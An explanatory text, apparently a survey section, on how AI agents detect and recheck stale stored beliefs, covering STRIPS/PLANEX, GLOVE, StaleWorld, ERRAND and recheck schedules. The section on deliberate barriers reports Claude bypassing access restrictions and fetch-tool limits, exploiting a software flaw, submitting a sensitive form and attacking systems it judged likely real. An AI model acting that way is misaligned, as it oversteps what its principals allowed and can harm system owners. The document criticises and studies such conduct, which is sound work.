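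How strongly a result suggests that an agent's notes are out of date depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is if the notes are stale than if they are good. Suppose that 1% of an agent's notes about booking services are stale, and that calls fail 90% of the time when based on a stale note and 1% of the time when based on a good one. A failure raises the probability that the note is stale from 1% to 48%. A slow reply might be only four times as likely if the note is stale, which would raise the probability to 4%. A slow reply, a missing field and an odd price, each four times as likely if the note is stale, would together raise it to 39%. They would be weaker evidence if a busy server had caused both the slow reply and the missing field. An agent can also add up weak signs over many calls with a CUSUM (cumulative sum) score, as an operator can with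 failed calls.

The ratio for the payment is 1, because a transfer to a working account is equally likely to go through whoever owns the account. A hundred successful payments would therefore be no evidence that the friend still owns it. An agent that treats each success as confirmation would become more confident in its note with every payment to the stranger. Wu and colleagues cite research finding that confidence based on past successes is most inflated for the notes that agents reuse most.

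*GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) states that no method that learns from experience can detect a change in the world if the change affects neither the interaction nor any later feedback.

When an action succeeds despite an outdated belief, a tool's designer can sometimes make the error detectable by returning more information. If the payment service showed the account holder's name before sending the money, the assistant could compare it with the friend's. Yin and Du tested a physical version of this with a small wheeled robot that had learned where a blue block stood in a cardboard maze. After they swapped the blue block with a green one, a robot that relied on its memory kept returning to the old spot. A second version used a vision model to identify the block on arrival, found a green one and corrected its memory. If it had checked only that it had reached the stored location, it would have counted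 every trip as a success.

### Checking the rest of the plan before each step

Robot researchers worked on this problem half a century ago with Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that had a television camera and a bar for pushing boxes. Shakey's computer kept a model of the robot's surroundings as a list of statements, such as "this door is open". A program called STRIPS planned a sequence of actions, and another program, PLANEX, supervised them. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains that making a new plan after every step would have removed many of the difficulties but would have taken too long. Planning four steps took the computer about two minutes.

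Fikes and colleagues stored each plan in a triangle table, which has a row and a column for each step. Each cell lists the statements that one step makes true and that are still true when a later step begins, and marks the ones the later step needs. An extra column lists the conditions that have to hold from the start. PLANEX uses the table to find everything that must be true for the rest of the plan to work. Fikes and colleagues call this set of conditions a kernel.

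In their first test problem, the robot has a four-step plan to push two boxes together and then go into the next room. The table below lists the kernels for this plan, without the facts that do not change, such as which rooms the door connects.

| Stage | What has to be true for the rest of the plan to work |
|---|---|
| Step 1: go to box 2 | Robot and both boxes in the first room, door open |
| Step 2: push box 2 to box 1 | Robot beside box 2, both boxes in the first room, door open |
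| Step 3: go to the door | Robot in the first room, boxes together, door open |
| Step 4: go through the door | Robot beside the door, boxes together, door open |
| Goal | Robot in the next room, boxes together |

After each action, PLANEX checks the rows from the bottom up and carries out the step in the first row that holds. If the goal row holds, it stops. If no row holds, it calls STRIPS for a new plan. This order lets the robot skip work that is already done. If somebody pushes the boxes together before the robot starts, the row for step 3 holds and the robot goes straight to the door.

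Suppose somebody closes the door while the robot is pushing the box. Only step 4 uses the door, but "door open" appears in the row for every step. If the robot sees the door close, every row fails and STRIPS starts looking for another way before the robot heads for the door. A program that checked only the conditions of the next step would send the robot to the door first, because going to a door does not require it to be open.

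Shakey wastes only a short drive by making that mistake, but the consequences can be much worse for a software agent. Suppose an assistant moves a firm to a new phone provider in four steps: it exports the contacts, cancels the old contract, signs the new one with a discount code, and imports the contacts. The code expires during the export. If the assistant checks only the conditions of the next step, it cancels the old contract and then discovers that the new one costs twice as much. Checking the conditions of every remaining step would let it find the expired code and stop before cancelling the old contract.

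A weakness of this check is that PLANEX compares the kernels with the robot's model, not with the room itself. If the robot is facing the boxes when the door closes, the model still lists the door as open, so the row for step 3 holds and the robot drives to a closed door. An agent can use kernels to identify which beliefs matter to its plan, but it needs a fresh observation to learn that one of them has become false.

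*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) traces an anticipated run in which a robot has to bring three boxes together and the model contains three errors.

1. On its way to the first box, the robot bumps into a box that is missing from the model. It backs off, photographs the box and adds it to the model. PLANEX then repeats the same action, and this time the route goes around the obstacle.
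2. The robot reaches the place where the model puts the first box and touches nothing. It takes another picture and corrects the box's position, which turns out to be next to the second box. PLANEX therefore skips the step of pushing them together.
3. The robot goes to fetch the third box and finds that a door listed as open is closed. It corrects the model, and STRIPS plans a longer route through two other doors.

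In the first of these steps, the robot repeats a failed action and gets past the obstacle only because it has corrected its model in between. With the old model, it would have taken the same route and hit the obstacle again.

Nilsson (1985) argued in *Triangle Tables* that the reasoning behind the tables still seemed relevant, and proposed them as the basis of a programming language for robots. A language-model agent can choose each action afresh with the latest results in its input, which was impractical for Shakey. However, it usually has no list of what the remaining steps depend on, so it may not recognise that a result from step 1 has ruled out step 4. SkillGuard, described earlier, partly fills this gap by listing what a stored procedure assumes.

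### Finding out why an action failed

Shakey's builders expected that an action might not have its intended effect, a sensor might be inaccurate, and small mechanical errors might add up. An agent that treats every unexpected result as evidence that the world has changed will therefore replace correct information with errors.

Suppose an assistant tries to book a meeting room and gets an error. The room may have closed for good, which makes the assistant's note stale. The booking service may be down. The assistant may have sent the date in the wrong format. Or the company may reserve that room for its directors. Four tests help to separate these explanations, and the table shows the usual result of each:

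| Cause | Repeat the booking | Look at the office floor plan | Book a room that worked yesterday | Ask the office manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The room has closed | Fails again | Room missing | Works | "It closed last week" |
| The service is down | Works after a while | Room listed | Fails | "The system is down" |
| The assistant's own mistake | Fails again | Room listed | Works, if sent in the right format | "Your date is wrong" |
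| A rule forbids it | Fails again | Room listed | Works | "That room is for directors" |

The first three tests can identify a closed room or a broken service. They cannot tell a mistake from a rule, because the last two rows differ only once the assistant asks. If mistakes start out four times as likely as rules, they are still four times as likely after all three tests.

An agent could vary its request to find out why a booking failed. If it changes the date format and the booking goes through, the problem was probably a formatting mistake. But if the company reserves the room for certain people, an agent that keeps trying variations is looking for a way around the rule, and it may find one, for example by entering a director's name.

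The error message often gives the reason, so an agent should read it before running any test. Web services have standard codes for this:

| Code | Meaning | Likely cause | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | The request is malformed | The agent's mistake | Correct the request |
| 403 | The server refuses the request | A rule | Stop and ask |
| 410 | The page is gone for good | A changed world | Withdraw the note |
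| 429 | Too many requests | A rule | Slow down |
| 503 | The service is unavailable for now | A faulty tool | Wait and repeat |

HTTP status codes are not always reliable. A 404 ("not found") can mean that the page has moved, that the agent mistyped the address, or that the server is hiding a page the agent has no right to see, as GitHub does with private projects.

Repeating an action is the easiest test, but it is safe only if a second attempt does no harm. When a payment times out, the money may already have been sent, and trying again may pay the recipient twice. The agent should look up the first payment's status instead.

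### Agents that test their own notes

An agent that never learns from its results fails much more often when its notes are stale. Wu and colleagues gave an agent 26 notes about a simulated world in which paths closed and settings changed without notice. When nobody maintained the notes, the agent succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on still-accurate notes and 6.3% of the steps that relied on stale ones.

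GLOVE, the system that Yin and Du built, uses clashes between notes and results to correct the notes. It works in four steps:

1. The agent stores a record of each action: the situation, what it did and what happened.
2. After a new action, GLOVE looks up earlier records of the same action in the same situation. It counts the new result as a surprise if that result was rare or absent in those records.
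3. If surprises occur a set number of times in a row, GLOVE repeats the action to see what happens now.
4. It deletes the old records and stores the new results.

An agent is less likely to mistake chance events for changes if it waits for several surprises in a row. Suppose a shop's website shows a pop-up on 10% of visits. Ten stored visits will include no pop-up 35% of the time, so the next pop-up may look like a change to the site. Two consecutive visits will both show a pop-up only 1% of the time.

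How often GLOVE should repeat an action depends on how predictable the world is. If the same action always has the same result, one repeat is enough. Otherwise, Yin and Du prove that this number of repeats suffices:

repeats = 2 (K ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / e²

Here K is the number of possible results, e is the acceptable total error across their estimated probabilities, and d is the acceptable chance of a larger error. With two possible results, estimating each probability to within 25 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 36 repeats. Estimating it to within 10 points takes 220, which is impractical for most real tools, but fewer repeats may be enough when the change is large.

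The researchers tested GLOVE with GPT-4o in two simulated worlds whose rules changed twice. In one, a shopping website, an advertisement with several buttons appeared after the agent clicked "Buy Now", and each change altered which button completed the purchase. In the other, a frozen lake, the holes moved. The table gives the share of 20 rounds in which the agent succeeded. MemoryBank is an existing memory system in which older notes gradually fade.

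| Memory | Shop: before | Shop: first change | Shop: second change | Lake: before | Lake: first change | Lake: second change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Plain notes | 85% | 0% | 0% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain notes with GLOVE | 85% | 85% | 95% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| MemoryBank | 85% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 45% |
| MemoryBank with GLOVE | 100% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 70% | 65% |

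With plain notes, the agent failed in all 20 rounds after each change. It probably kept pressing the button its notes recommended, but the success rate does not show whether it repeated the same click. Letting notes fade with age helped a little, but did not identify which notes had become false.

In Sun and Zhang's experiment on a similar lake, described earlier, agents did best with no list because they could see the whole grid. Here the agent could observe only its position and the kind of tile it was on, and without notes it almost never crossed. When an agent can't see the whole world, discarding all its old notes works poorly, so it has to work out which ones to keep.

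Yin and Du also tried changes that left the screen looking the same. In the shop, the meaning of "warm colour" in a customer's request changed from yellow to red, and only the score after the purchase revealed the change. The average score with plain notes fell from 100 to 75, below the 87.5 of an agent with no notes. With GLOVE, it fell from 97.5 to 93.8. This result depends on the score. A real shop would send the yellow shirt and give no score, so the agent would learn of the mistake only if the customer complained.

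### Beliefs that an agent never tests again

An agent learns only from the actions it takes, so a note to avoid something can outlast the reason for avoiding it. On the frozen lake, Yin and Du compared GLOVE with simpler ways of updating notes, this time with a Qwen model. Each method had 20 attempts after each change. In a separate comparison, each had 310 interactions with the lake, and GLOVE's checks counted toward its total.

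| Method | Successes after the first change | Successes after the second change | Successes in 310 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOVE | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 31 |
| Keep only the latest result | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 16 |
| Reset after an alarm similar to CUSUM | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 14 |
| Forget old notes at regular intervals | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 18 |

Keeping only the latest result worked as well as GLOVE after the first change but never worked after the second. After the first change, the agent learned that moving down led into a hole. The second change made that move safe again, but the agent never chose it in 381 actions, so it never got the result that would have corrected its note.

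GLOVE resolved the deadlock by testing notes it had reason to suspect, even when the agent would otherwise have avoided the action. It used only 30 of its 310 interactions for these checks. After the second change, the agent with GLOVE succeeded 75% of the time across ten runs, while the agent with plain notes never succeeded.

An agent that moves around a lot can get out of the deadlock without making a special trip. Wu and colleagues' system, ERRAND, stops using a doubtful note but keeps comparing it with whatever the agent happens to observe. If the agent passes a path that it had marked as closed and finds it open, the system can start using the note again.

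An agent can safely repeat actions on purpose in a simulated lake, where falling into a hole uses up one attempt, but not when the actions are payments, deletions or emails. For actions that an agent can't safely repeat, GLOVE sets the contradicted note aside until ordinary work provides new evidence. On the lake, the agent using this approach recovered from the first change at round 32 and the second at round 54, compared with rounds 26 and 45 when it could repeat actions freely.

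### When the barrier is deliberate

When Shakey came to a closed door, it found another way round. That made sense in a laboratory where nobody had closed the door to keep the robot out, but it does harm when someone has closed a door for that reason.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of action that the company's model, Claude, should not have taken. Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

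These categories do not distinguish cases where Claude mistook the restrictions for faults from cases where it recognised them and carried on. Better diagnosis would fix only the first problem. Other incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises, suggest that the second problem also exists. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to include stronger signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. Like the Waymo vehicle that detected the flood and drove on, it had the relevant information but did not act on it. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to carry out an attack.

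An agent that considers why it has met a barrier will usually do better to ask the owner than to work around it. Suppose that four barriers in five are faults and that a workaround saves ten minutes when the barrier is a fault. Workarounds then save an average of eight minutes per barrier. Since one barrier in five is deliberate, they are worthwhile only if getting past a deliberate barrier does less harm than losing 40 minutes. Reading data that somebody has chosen to protect can easily do more harm than that. Asking the owner always causes a delay but avoids this harm.

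An agent's information about its permissions can also go out of date. Suppose an agent's notes say that a sales database is open to its team, but one morning the database requires a password that the agent does not have. The agent could conclude that only the way to reach the data has changed and look for another way in, or that its team may no longer have access and ask the database's owner. The password request fits both explanations, so the agent should assume that its team may have lost access until the owner confirms otherwise.

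An operator can also limit the damage from a wrong conclusion by restricting what the agent can reach. Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). An agent without web access can still misread a barrier, but it can't submit a form to a real agency.

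## Rechecking a belief before acting on it

The methods described so far can all miss a change if nobody announces it, no other agent encounters it, no sensor is monitoring it, and an action based on the old belief appears to succeed. When the friend's phone number passed to someone else, the assistant could have found out only by looking the number up again before paying. A recheck is a new observation of this kind, made to test a stored belief before the agent relies on it.

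Rechecks take time, money or steps that the agent could use for its task. An agent that rechecks everything may lose much of the benefit of memory, so it needs a way to decide which beliefs to check and when.

### What silent changes do to an agent with a memory

Ren and Zhang measured the damage with StaleWorld (November 2026), a set of 787 tasks in simulated apps for music, payments, messages, email, notes and files. An agent attempts each task six times. The researchers leave one copy of the simulated world unchanged and edit the databases in the other after the third attempt, for example by moving a phone number to another contact, without giving the agent any sign of the edit. The task, the model and the step limit are the same in both copies, so the comparison separates the effect of the change from the difficulty of the task.

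The table shows how often three agents succeeded in attempts four to six on the 700 main tasks. All three ran on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. Cost is one unit for each call to an app, five for each call to the language model and one for every thousand tokens.

| Agent | Success, unchanged world | Success, changed world | Cost per success, changed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% | 219 |
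| Trusts its notes | 83.4% | 18.4% | 379 |
| Rechecks its notes | 80.7% | 70.6% | 163 |

The agent that trusted its notes did best until the world changed, then did far worse than the agent with no notes. It gave the old answer in all 1,260 later attempts at questions it had answered correctly before the change.

Some tasks required an action, such as sending money or a text message. In 849 attempts at these tasks after the change, the agent that trusted its notes acted on the wrong target 143 times, and the agent without memory did so once. Yet the agent that trusted its notes completed more of these tasks, 43.3% compared with 37.1%, because old notes still helped with the parts that had not changed. An operator who looked only at completion rates would therefore have preferred it, despite its errors.

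### Storing the reasons with the note

The third agent in the table uses Ren and Zhang's remedy, which they call a derivation certificate. Each note carries the queries that justified it, and a program runs them again before the agent may reuse the note. For the payment to a friend, it works like this:

1. The first time, the assistant does the task the long way. It looks up the phone number and finds the friend's payment account. It saves the account in a note, together with the lookup and its result. The lookup is read-only, so repeating it changes nothing.
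2. When the task comes up again, a program tests the note against itself by asking whether the stored account follows from the stored lookup result. This needs no call to any app, and it catches notes that somebody has tampered with.
3. The program runs the lookup again and compares the new result with the stored one.
4. If they match, the assistant uses the note. It still has to make the payment, because the note only establishes whom to pay.
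5. If they differ, the assistant drops the note, solves the task afresh and saves a new one.

The second and third steps need no language model, so rechecking costs little. After the change, the agent that rechecked succeeded slightly more often than the agent without memory, and its cost per success was 26% lower. On the first attempt after the change, it succeeded less often (65.7% against 70.1%) because its notes were no use. On the next two attempts, it had new notes and succeeded more often (73.1% against 68.3%).

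The checks rejected all 537 notes that the change had made false, and none of the 4,615 notes that passed led to a stale answer. When the researchers changed only unrelated records, the checks rejected none of 3,271 notes, whereas the coarse check described earlier often raised false alarms over such changes.

These scores are perfect partly because the researchers wrote the queries for each type of task by hand and also designed the changes. For 87 other tasks, the language model had to write its own queries. It produced usable checks for 54 of them, and these caught 34 of 37 outdated notes. The checks for the other three left out a fact that the task depended on. The success rate after the change was 55.9%, about the same as without memory (55.2%) and well above the 36.8% for an agent that trusted its notes.

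A hand-written check can also leave something out. Suppose an agent has stored the name of a user's most-played song. Rereading every song's play count takes many calls, so a shorter check confirms that the list contains the same songs and rereads only the counts of the three that led it when the agent saved the note. If a song from twentieth place has since overtaken all three while their counts stayed the same, the check accepts the outdated answer. Ren and Zhang arranged jumps like this in 18 tasks, and the short check missed every one. Checking all the items caught every one but needed about 28 calls on average instead of 9.

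### Checking every note on every use

VAIL (2026), which Ren and Zhang describe as one of the systems most closely related to theirs, attaches a small program to each stored record and runs it whenever an agent wants to use the record, regardless of cost. The agent can inspect a record it finds but can't act on it until the program has run.

Ren and Zhang tested a stand-in for VAIL, rather than VAIL itself, that checks every note. On 100 tasks after a change, it succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 70.7% for a version that skipped resource-heavy checks, and the two used similar resources (166 and 161 units per success). Skipping checks made little difference because nearly every check in this benchmark took far fewer resources than solving the task again.

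That is less true of conclusions that rest on many facts. In a simpler simulation with 5,000 configurations, checking every input to a total took as much work as recomputing it (11.5 units each), so an agent might as well skip the stored total and redo the sum.

Agents also have to choose which beliefs to recheck when a check means going somewhere or interrupting a person. A warehouse robot has to drive to the shelf, and an assistant that asks its user to confirm every remembered detail will soon annoy the user.

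### What a check is worth

ERRAND, the system by Wu and colleagues that treats each recheck as a cost to weigh against the agent's tasks, makes this choice with two formulas. The first extends the earlier single-change formula to facts that can change back. With h and m again as the rates at which a fact stops being true and becomes true again, the chance q that it is false at time t after the last look is

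q(t) = s + (q(0) - s) × exp(-(h + m)t), with s = h/(h + m)

Here q(0) is the chance that it was false just after the last look, and s is the level at which the doubt settles.

Suppose a driver knows a shortcut that closes once in 50 days on average and reopens after about 10. The closing rate h is then 0.02 per day, the reopening rate m is 0.1 per day, and the long-run probability s that the shortcut is closed is 16.7%. If the driver has just seen it open, q(0), the initial probability that it is closed, is zero.

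The second formula gives the value of a check:

value = min(q × loss, (1 - q) × gain)

The loss is what the agent suffers by acting on the belief when it is false, and the gain is what it misses by ignoring the belief when it is true. If the agent is relying on the belief, a check helps only by revealing that it is false, which has probability q, so the expected benefit is q times the loss. If the agent is ignoring the belief, a check helps only by revealing that it is true, so the expected benefit is (1 - q) times the gain. When the agent chooses the better of these two options, the expected benefit of a check is the smaller of the two products.

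If the shortcut saves 6 minutes when open and costs 24 minutes when closed, and the driver can phone somebody who lives there, the call is worth:

| Days since the driver saw the shortcut open | Chance that it is closed | Value of a call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.5 minutes |
| 5 | 7.5% | 1.8 minutes |
| 10 | 11.6% | 2.8 minutes |
| 30 | 16.2% | 3.9 minutes |

A two-minute call is worth making from about the sixth day, when the chance of a closure reaches 8.3%. A call is most valuable when that chance is 20%, because the two routes are then equally good. If a reliable neighbour tells the driver that the shortcut has closed, the chance might rise to 95%. A call would then save only 0.3 minutes on average, less than the time it takes, so the driver should go the other way without calling.

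ERRAND multiplies this value by how often the agent will use the belief and by how long the answer will stay useful, then divides by the number of actions the check takes. It makes the check only if the result exceeds a threshold, which rises as the budget for checks runs out. Ordinary use tests beliefs without extra actions, so a driver who takes the shortcut every morning never needs to phone.

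Wu and colleagues tested the system in the simulated world described earlier, where an agent without upkeep nearly always failed when it relied on a stale note. A small language model worked through 2,000 steps there. With a limit of 12 check actions per 100 steps, the overall success rates were:

- 51.1% with no checks;
- 61.9% for an eager policy, which checks doubtful notes at once without weighing the value of each check;
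- 71.9% for ERRAND.

Without the limit, ERRAND stopped checking on its own after using 11.0% of its steps on checks. The eager policy used 70.7% of its steps on checks and still scored 4.5 points lower than ERRAND did with the limit. It spent most of its time confirming things that were obviously true or unimportant.

In one pair of runs, a stored specification for a fuse changed at step 641. The eager policy had checked it at step 503, before the change, and its delivery failed when it used the old value at step 720. ERRAND had delayed its check. It saw the new specification at step 690 while checking something else nearby, and completed the same delivery at step 722.

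Most of ERRAND's advantage came from the order of its checks. Among policies that used the same share of steps for checking, those that checked at random, eagerly or at fixed intervals scored within about a point of one another. Better estimates of doubt added 2.6 points, and ranking the checks by value added another 10.3. The ranking depends on the estimates, though. In a separate test, ERRAND lost 13.0 points when its estimates of doubt were badly calibrated, and 5.0 points when it treated changes as permanent.

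Knowing exactly which notes were stale helped surprisingly little by itself. A policy that received the true labels and hid the stale notes reached only 53.8%, because hiding a note left the agent with no information, while checking would have given it the new value. All of these figures come from a simulated world and small models, and a real operator would have to estimate the losses and gains used in the formula.

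### The same belief, a different action

The loss in the formula depends on the action, so the same belief may need checking before one action but not before another. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that a user supplied 60 days ago. An agent can send printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. If it can't confirm the address, it shouldn't ship the item.

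They also prove that, when checks are imperfect, a large enough loss makes it best to decline without checking at all. Suppose that the address has a 10% chance of being out of date. A check costs $1 and gives the right answer nine times in ten, and holding the parcel back costs $5. The cheapest choice then depends on what a misdirected parcel would cost:

| Loss if the parcel goes astray | Cheapest choice | Expected cost |
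|---|---|---|
| $10 | Send it | $1.00 |
| $100 | Check first | $2.90 |
| $1,000 | Hold it back | $5.00 |

The first boundary is at about $21 and the second at $310. After the check confirms the address, there is still a 1.2% chance that it is wrong, which means an expected loss of about $12 on the $1,000 parcel. A more reliable check would raise the second boundary.

The AMV-GUARD system works out which stored beliefs an action depends on, then decides whether to check them, proceed or decline. In tests with simulated tools, it approved no harmful actions, while the harm rate was 66.7% for an agent that always proceeded and 23.7% for one that checked everything. Checking everything still led to harm because no check could settle some of the beliefs, and some checks returned wrong answers. AMV-GUARD spent 38% less on checks than the agent that checked everything. It also approved fewer proposed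 actions (44% against 63%), but the final success rates were almost equal (73.9% and 74.6%).

Language models choose badly which beliefs to recheck when they can recheck only a few. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, an agent inherits six notes about a business and may look up the sources of two. One note contains a warning that a targeted discount lost customers and must not be used again, but a newer record has withdrawn the warning. A competitor then cuts its prices, which gives the agent a reason to use the discount. In the main run, with six models, agents looked up the source of the warning about one time in five. They followed the outdated warning in 77.3% of the episodes in which a newer record had withdrawn it.

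When the researcher redirected one of the two checks to the warning, decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten other models gave a similar result. The warning's confident wording seems to have been part of the problem, since agents checked the same note about two thirds of the time when it did not state a prohibition.

Unlike a real agent, the researcher knew which note mattered. But in a related test, adding one sentence that told agents to prefer notes that limit one of their options had almost the same effect. Adding the date of the latest source record to each note made no clear difference. The instruction worked when the outdated note was a prohibition, but it might do nothing for an outdated permission, which can be more dangerous.

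In military targeting, acting on outdated information can kill civilians. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Newsweek describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, but its part in this strike is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief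 executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Without the Pentagon's findings, it is unclear whether nobody rechecked the target or somebody did and the warning was ignored.

### Schedules and expiry dates

Many systems recheck their beliefs on a schedule instead of judging each one separately. Cho and Garcia-Molina showed that checking every fact equally often works better than checking each one in proportion to how fast it changes.

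In one example, a web page changes nine times a day and another changes once. With a single check a day, checking the slow page keeps its copy correct for an extra six hours on average. Checking the fast page gains only 40 minutes, because it soon changes again. With ten checks a day, giving nine to the fast page and one to the slow page gains 12 hours in total across the two copies. Giving five to each gains 13.3 hours, and giving seven to the fast page and three to the slow page gains 13.7.

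Checking every item equally often provably works better than checking items in proportion to how often they change, whatever the mix of change rates. When checks are scarce, the best schedule never checks the items that change most often. For example, with five checks a day to divide among five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, the best schedule checks them 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 times a day, respectively.

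This result holds when the goal is to have as many correct copies as possible at any moment. If the goal is to keep copies from being out of date for long, the fastest-changing page gets the most checks, though only slightly more than the others. The calculation also treats every page as equally important. An agent that needs a fast-changing fact, such as the balance of a busy bank account, should look it up each time instead of storing it.

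Another approach is to rank items by their history of changes. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official registry of MCP servers, the services that give AI agents access to tools, for 89 days. Rechecking the 5% of entries that have changed most catches only about 20% of the known entries whose descriptions change next. An entry that has changed before is nearly five times as likely to change again, but only 5% of entries had any earlier description change. About half of all description changes were on new entries, which had no history.

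Bharti recommends comparing a fingerprint of each description with a saved one, rechecking whenever the two differ, and regularly going through the whole registry. This suits a registry because a program can read every entry with little effort and run the demanding audit only on the ones that changed.

For the same data, a schedule based on the average rate of change would check most entries far too often. On a typical day, about 1.5% of entries changed in some way. If every entry had changed at that rate, 36% would have changed within 30 days. Only 12% did, because the most active 5% of entries accounted for 61% of the changes and three quarters of the entries never changed.

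The simplest schedule is a time to live, a fixed period after which an agent discards a stored item or checks it again. If a fact changes once a year on average and its time to live is 30 days, 92% of items are still correct when they expire. When a fact does change, the outdated copy lasts another 15 days on average. A shorter period reduces that delay but discards or rechecks more copies that are still correct. Mao, Iyer and colleagues, in *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications*, call a time to live the standard method for caches but consider it impractical for applications that need very fresh data. A copy that must never be more than a second old needs a new fetch every second, even if the original changes once a month.

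Ren and Zhang compared rechecking notes with letting them expire after two, three or four attempts at a task. They tested this in sequences of ten attempts, with changes at irregular times.

| Method | Success after changes | Cost per success over all ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Expire after 2 attempts | 69.6% | 113 |
| Expire after 3 attempts | 70.1% | 99 |
| Expire after 4 attempts | 65.8% | 91 |
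| Recheck before each use | 89.1% | 59 |

Rechecking did best on both measures because it discarded a note only when the world had changed. It also showed the model which fact had changed, which may have helped the model recover.

A rechecking schedule matched to how long each kind of fact usually lasts can work well until those durations change. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, an agent with such a schedule succeeded 68.3% of the time when facts changed at the expected rates. Its success fell to 46.7% when they began to change at other rates, while ERRAND stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%.

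### Between the check and the action

A recheck protects an agent only if the agent sees the result before it acts. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a study of agents in shared workspaces, describes a case where a user asked Claude Opus 5 to run a prepared program. The model decided to inspect the program as well, but it sent the commands to run and inspect it in the same message. By the time it warned the user, the program had downloaded and run a script from a remote server.

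The world can change between an agent's check and its action. The chance of this is roughly the hazard rate times the length of the gap. If a phone number changes hands once in three years on average and ten seconds pass between check and payment, the chance is about 1 in 9 million. If other agents edit a shared file once a minute on average, a ten-second gap leaves a 15% chance that the file has changed. Checking the file again does not solve the problem, because there is always a gap after the last check.

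Databases can check that a record is unchanged as part of the write itself, a method called optimistic concurrency control. The agent reads a record along with its version number, say 7, and works out a change. It then sends the change on the condition that the record is still at version 7. The database tests the condition and writes the change in one step that nothing can interrupt. If another program has moved the record to version 8, the database rejects the write. The method is called "optimistic" because it locks nothing and assumes that such conflicts are rare.

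The web has a standard way to check that a page or record hasn't changed before overwriting it. A server can label each version with a code called an ETag, and a program can send this code back in an If-Match header when it changes the record. If the code no longer matches, the server returns error 412 and leaves the record unchanged. Unless the server requires such a check, an agent that omits the header may overwrite someone else's work without warning.

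Some coding agents apply the same rule to files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, will not edit a file that has changed since the agent last read it. Editing tools that replace an exact passage of text also give some protection, because the edit fails if the passage is no longer there.

After a rejection, the agent has to read the new version and reconsider whether its change still makes sense. If it only fetches the new version number and resends the same change, the version check passes and the write still overwrites the other person's edit.

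Version numbers also limit what an earlier check covers. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) tests agents that use records of past checks to decide whether to publish software packages. Each record applies to only one version of a package, so a pass for version 4 does not justify publishing version 5.

A conditional write tests only the condition it contains. When the friend's phone number passed to a stranger, the friend's payment account didn't have to change, so its version number could have stayed the same. The assistant needed to make the payment conditional on the account belonging to the current holder of the number. The payment service could test that only if it kept its own up-to-date record of who holds which number. Otherwise, the assistant's best option is to repeat the lookup just before it pays, which leaves the 1 in 9 million chance.

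Drivers cannot make a trip conditional either, but they can check the road shortly before they reach it. If the driver in the earlier example phones at five o'clock and reaches the shortcut at twenty to six, the chance that it has closed in the meantime is about 1 in 1,800, or 0.06%. A second call would be worth the two minutes it takes only if that chance were at least 8.3%.
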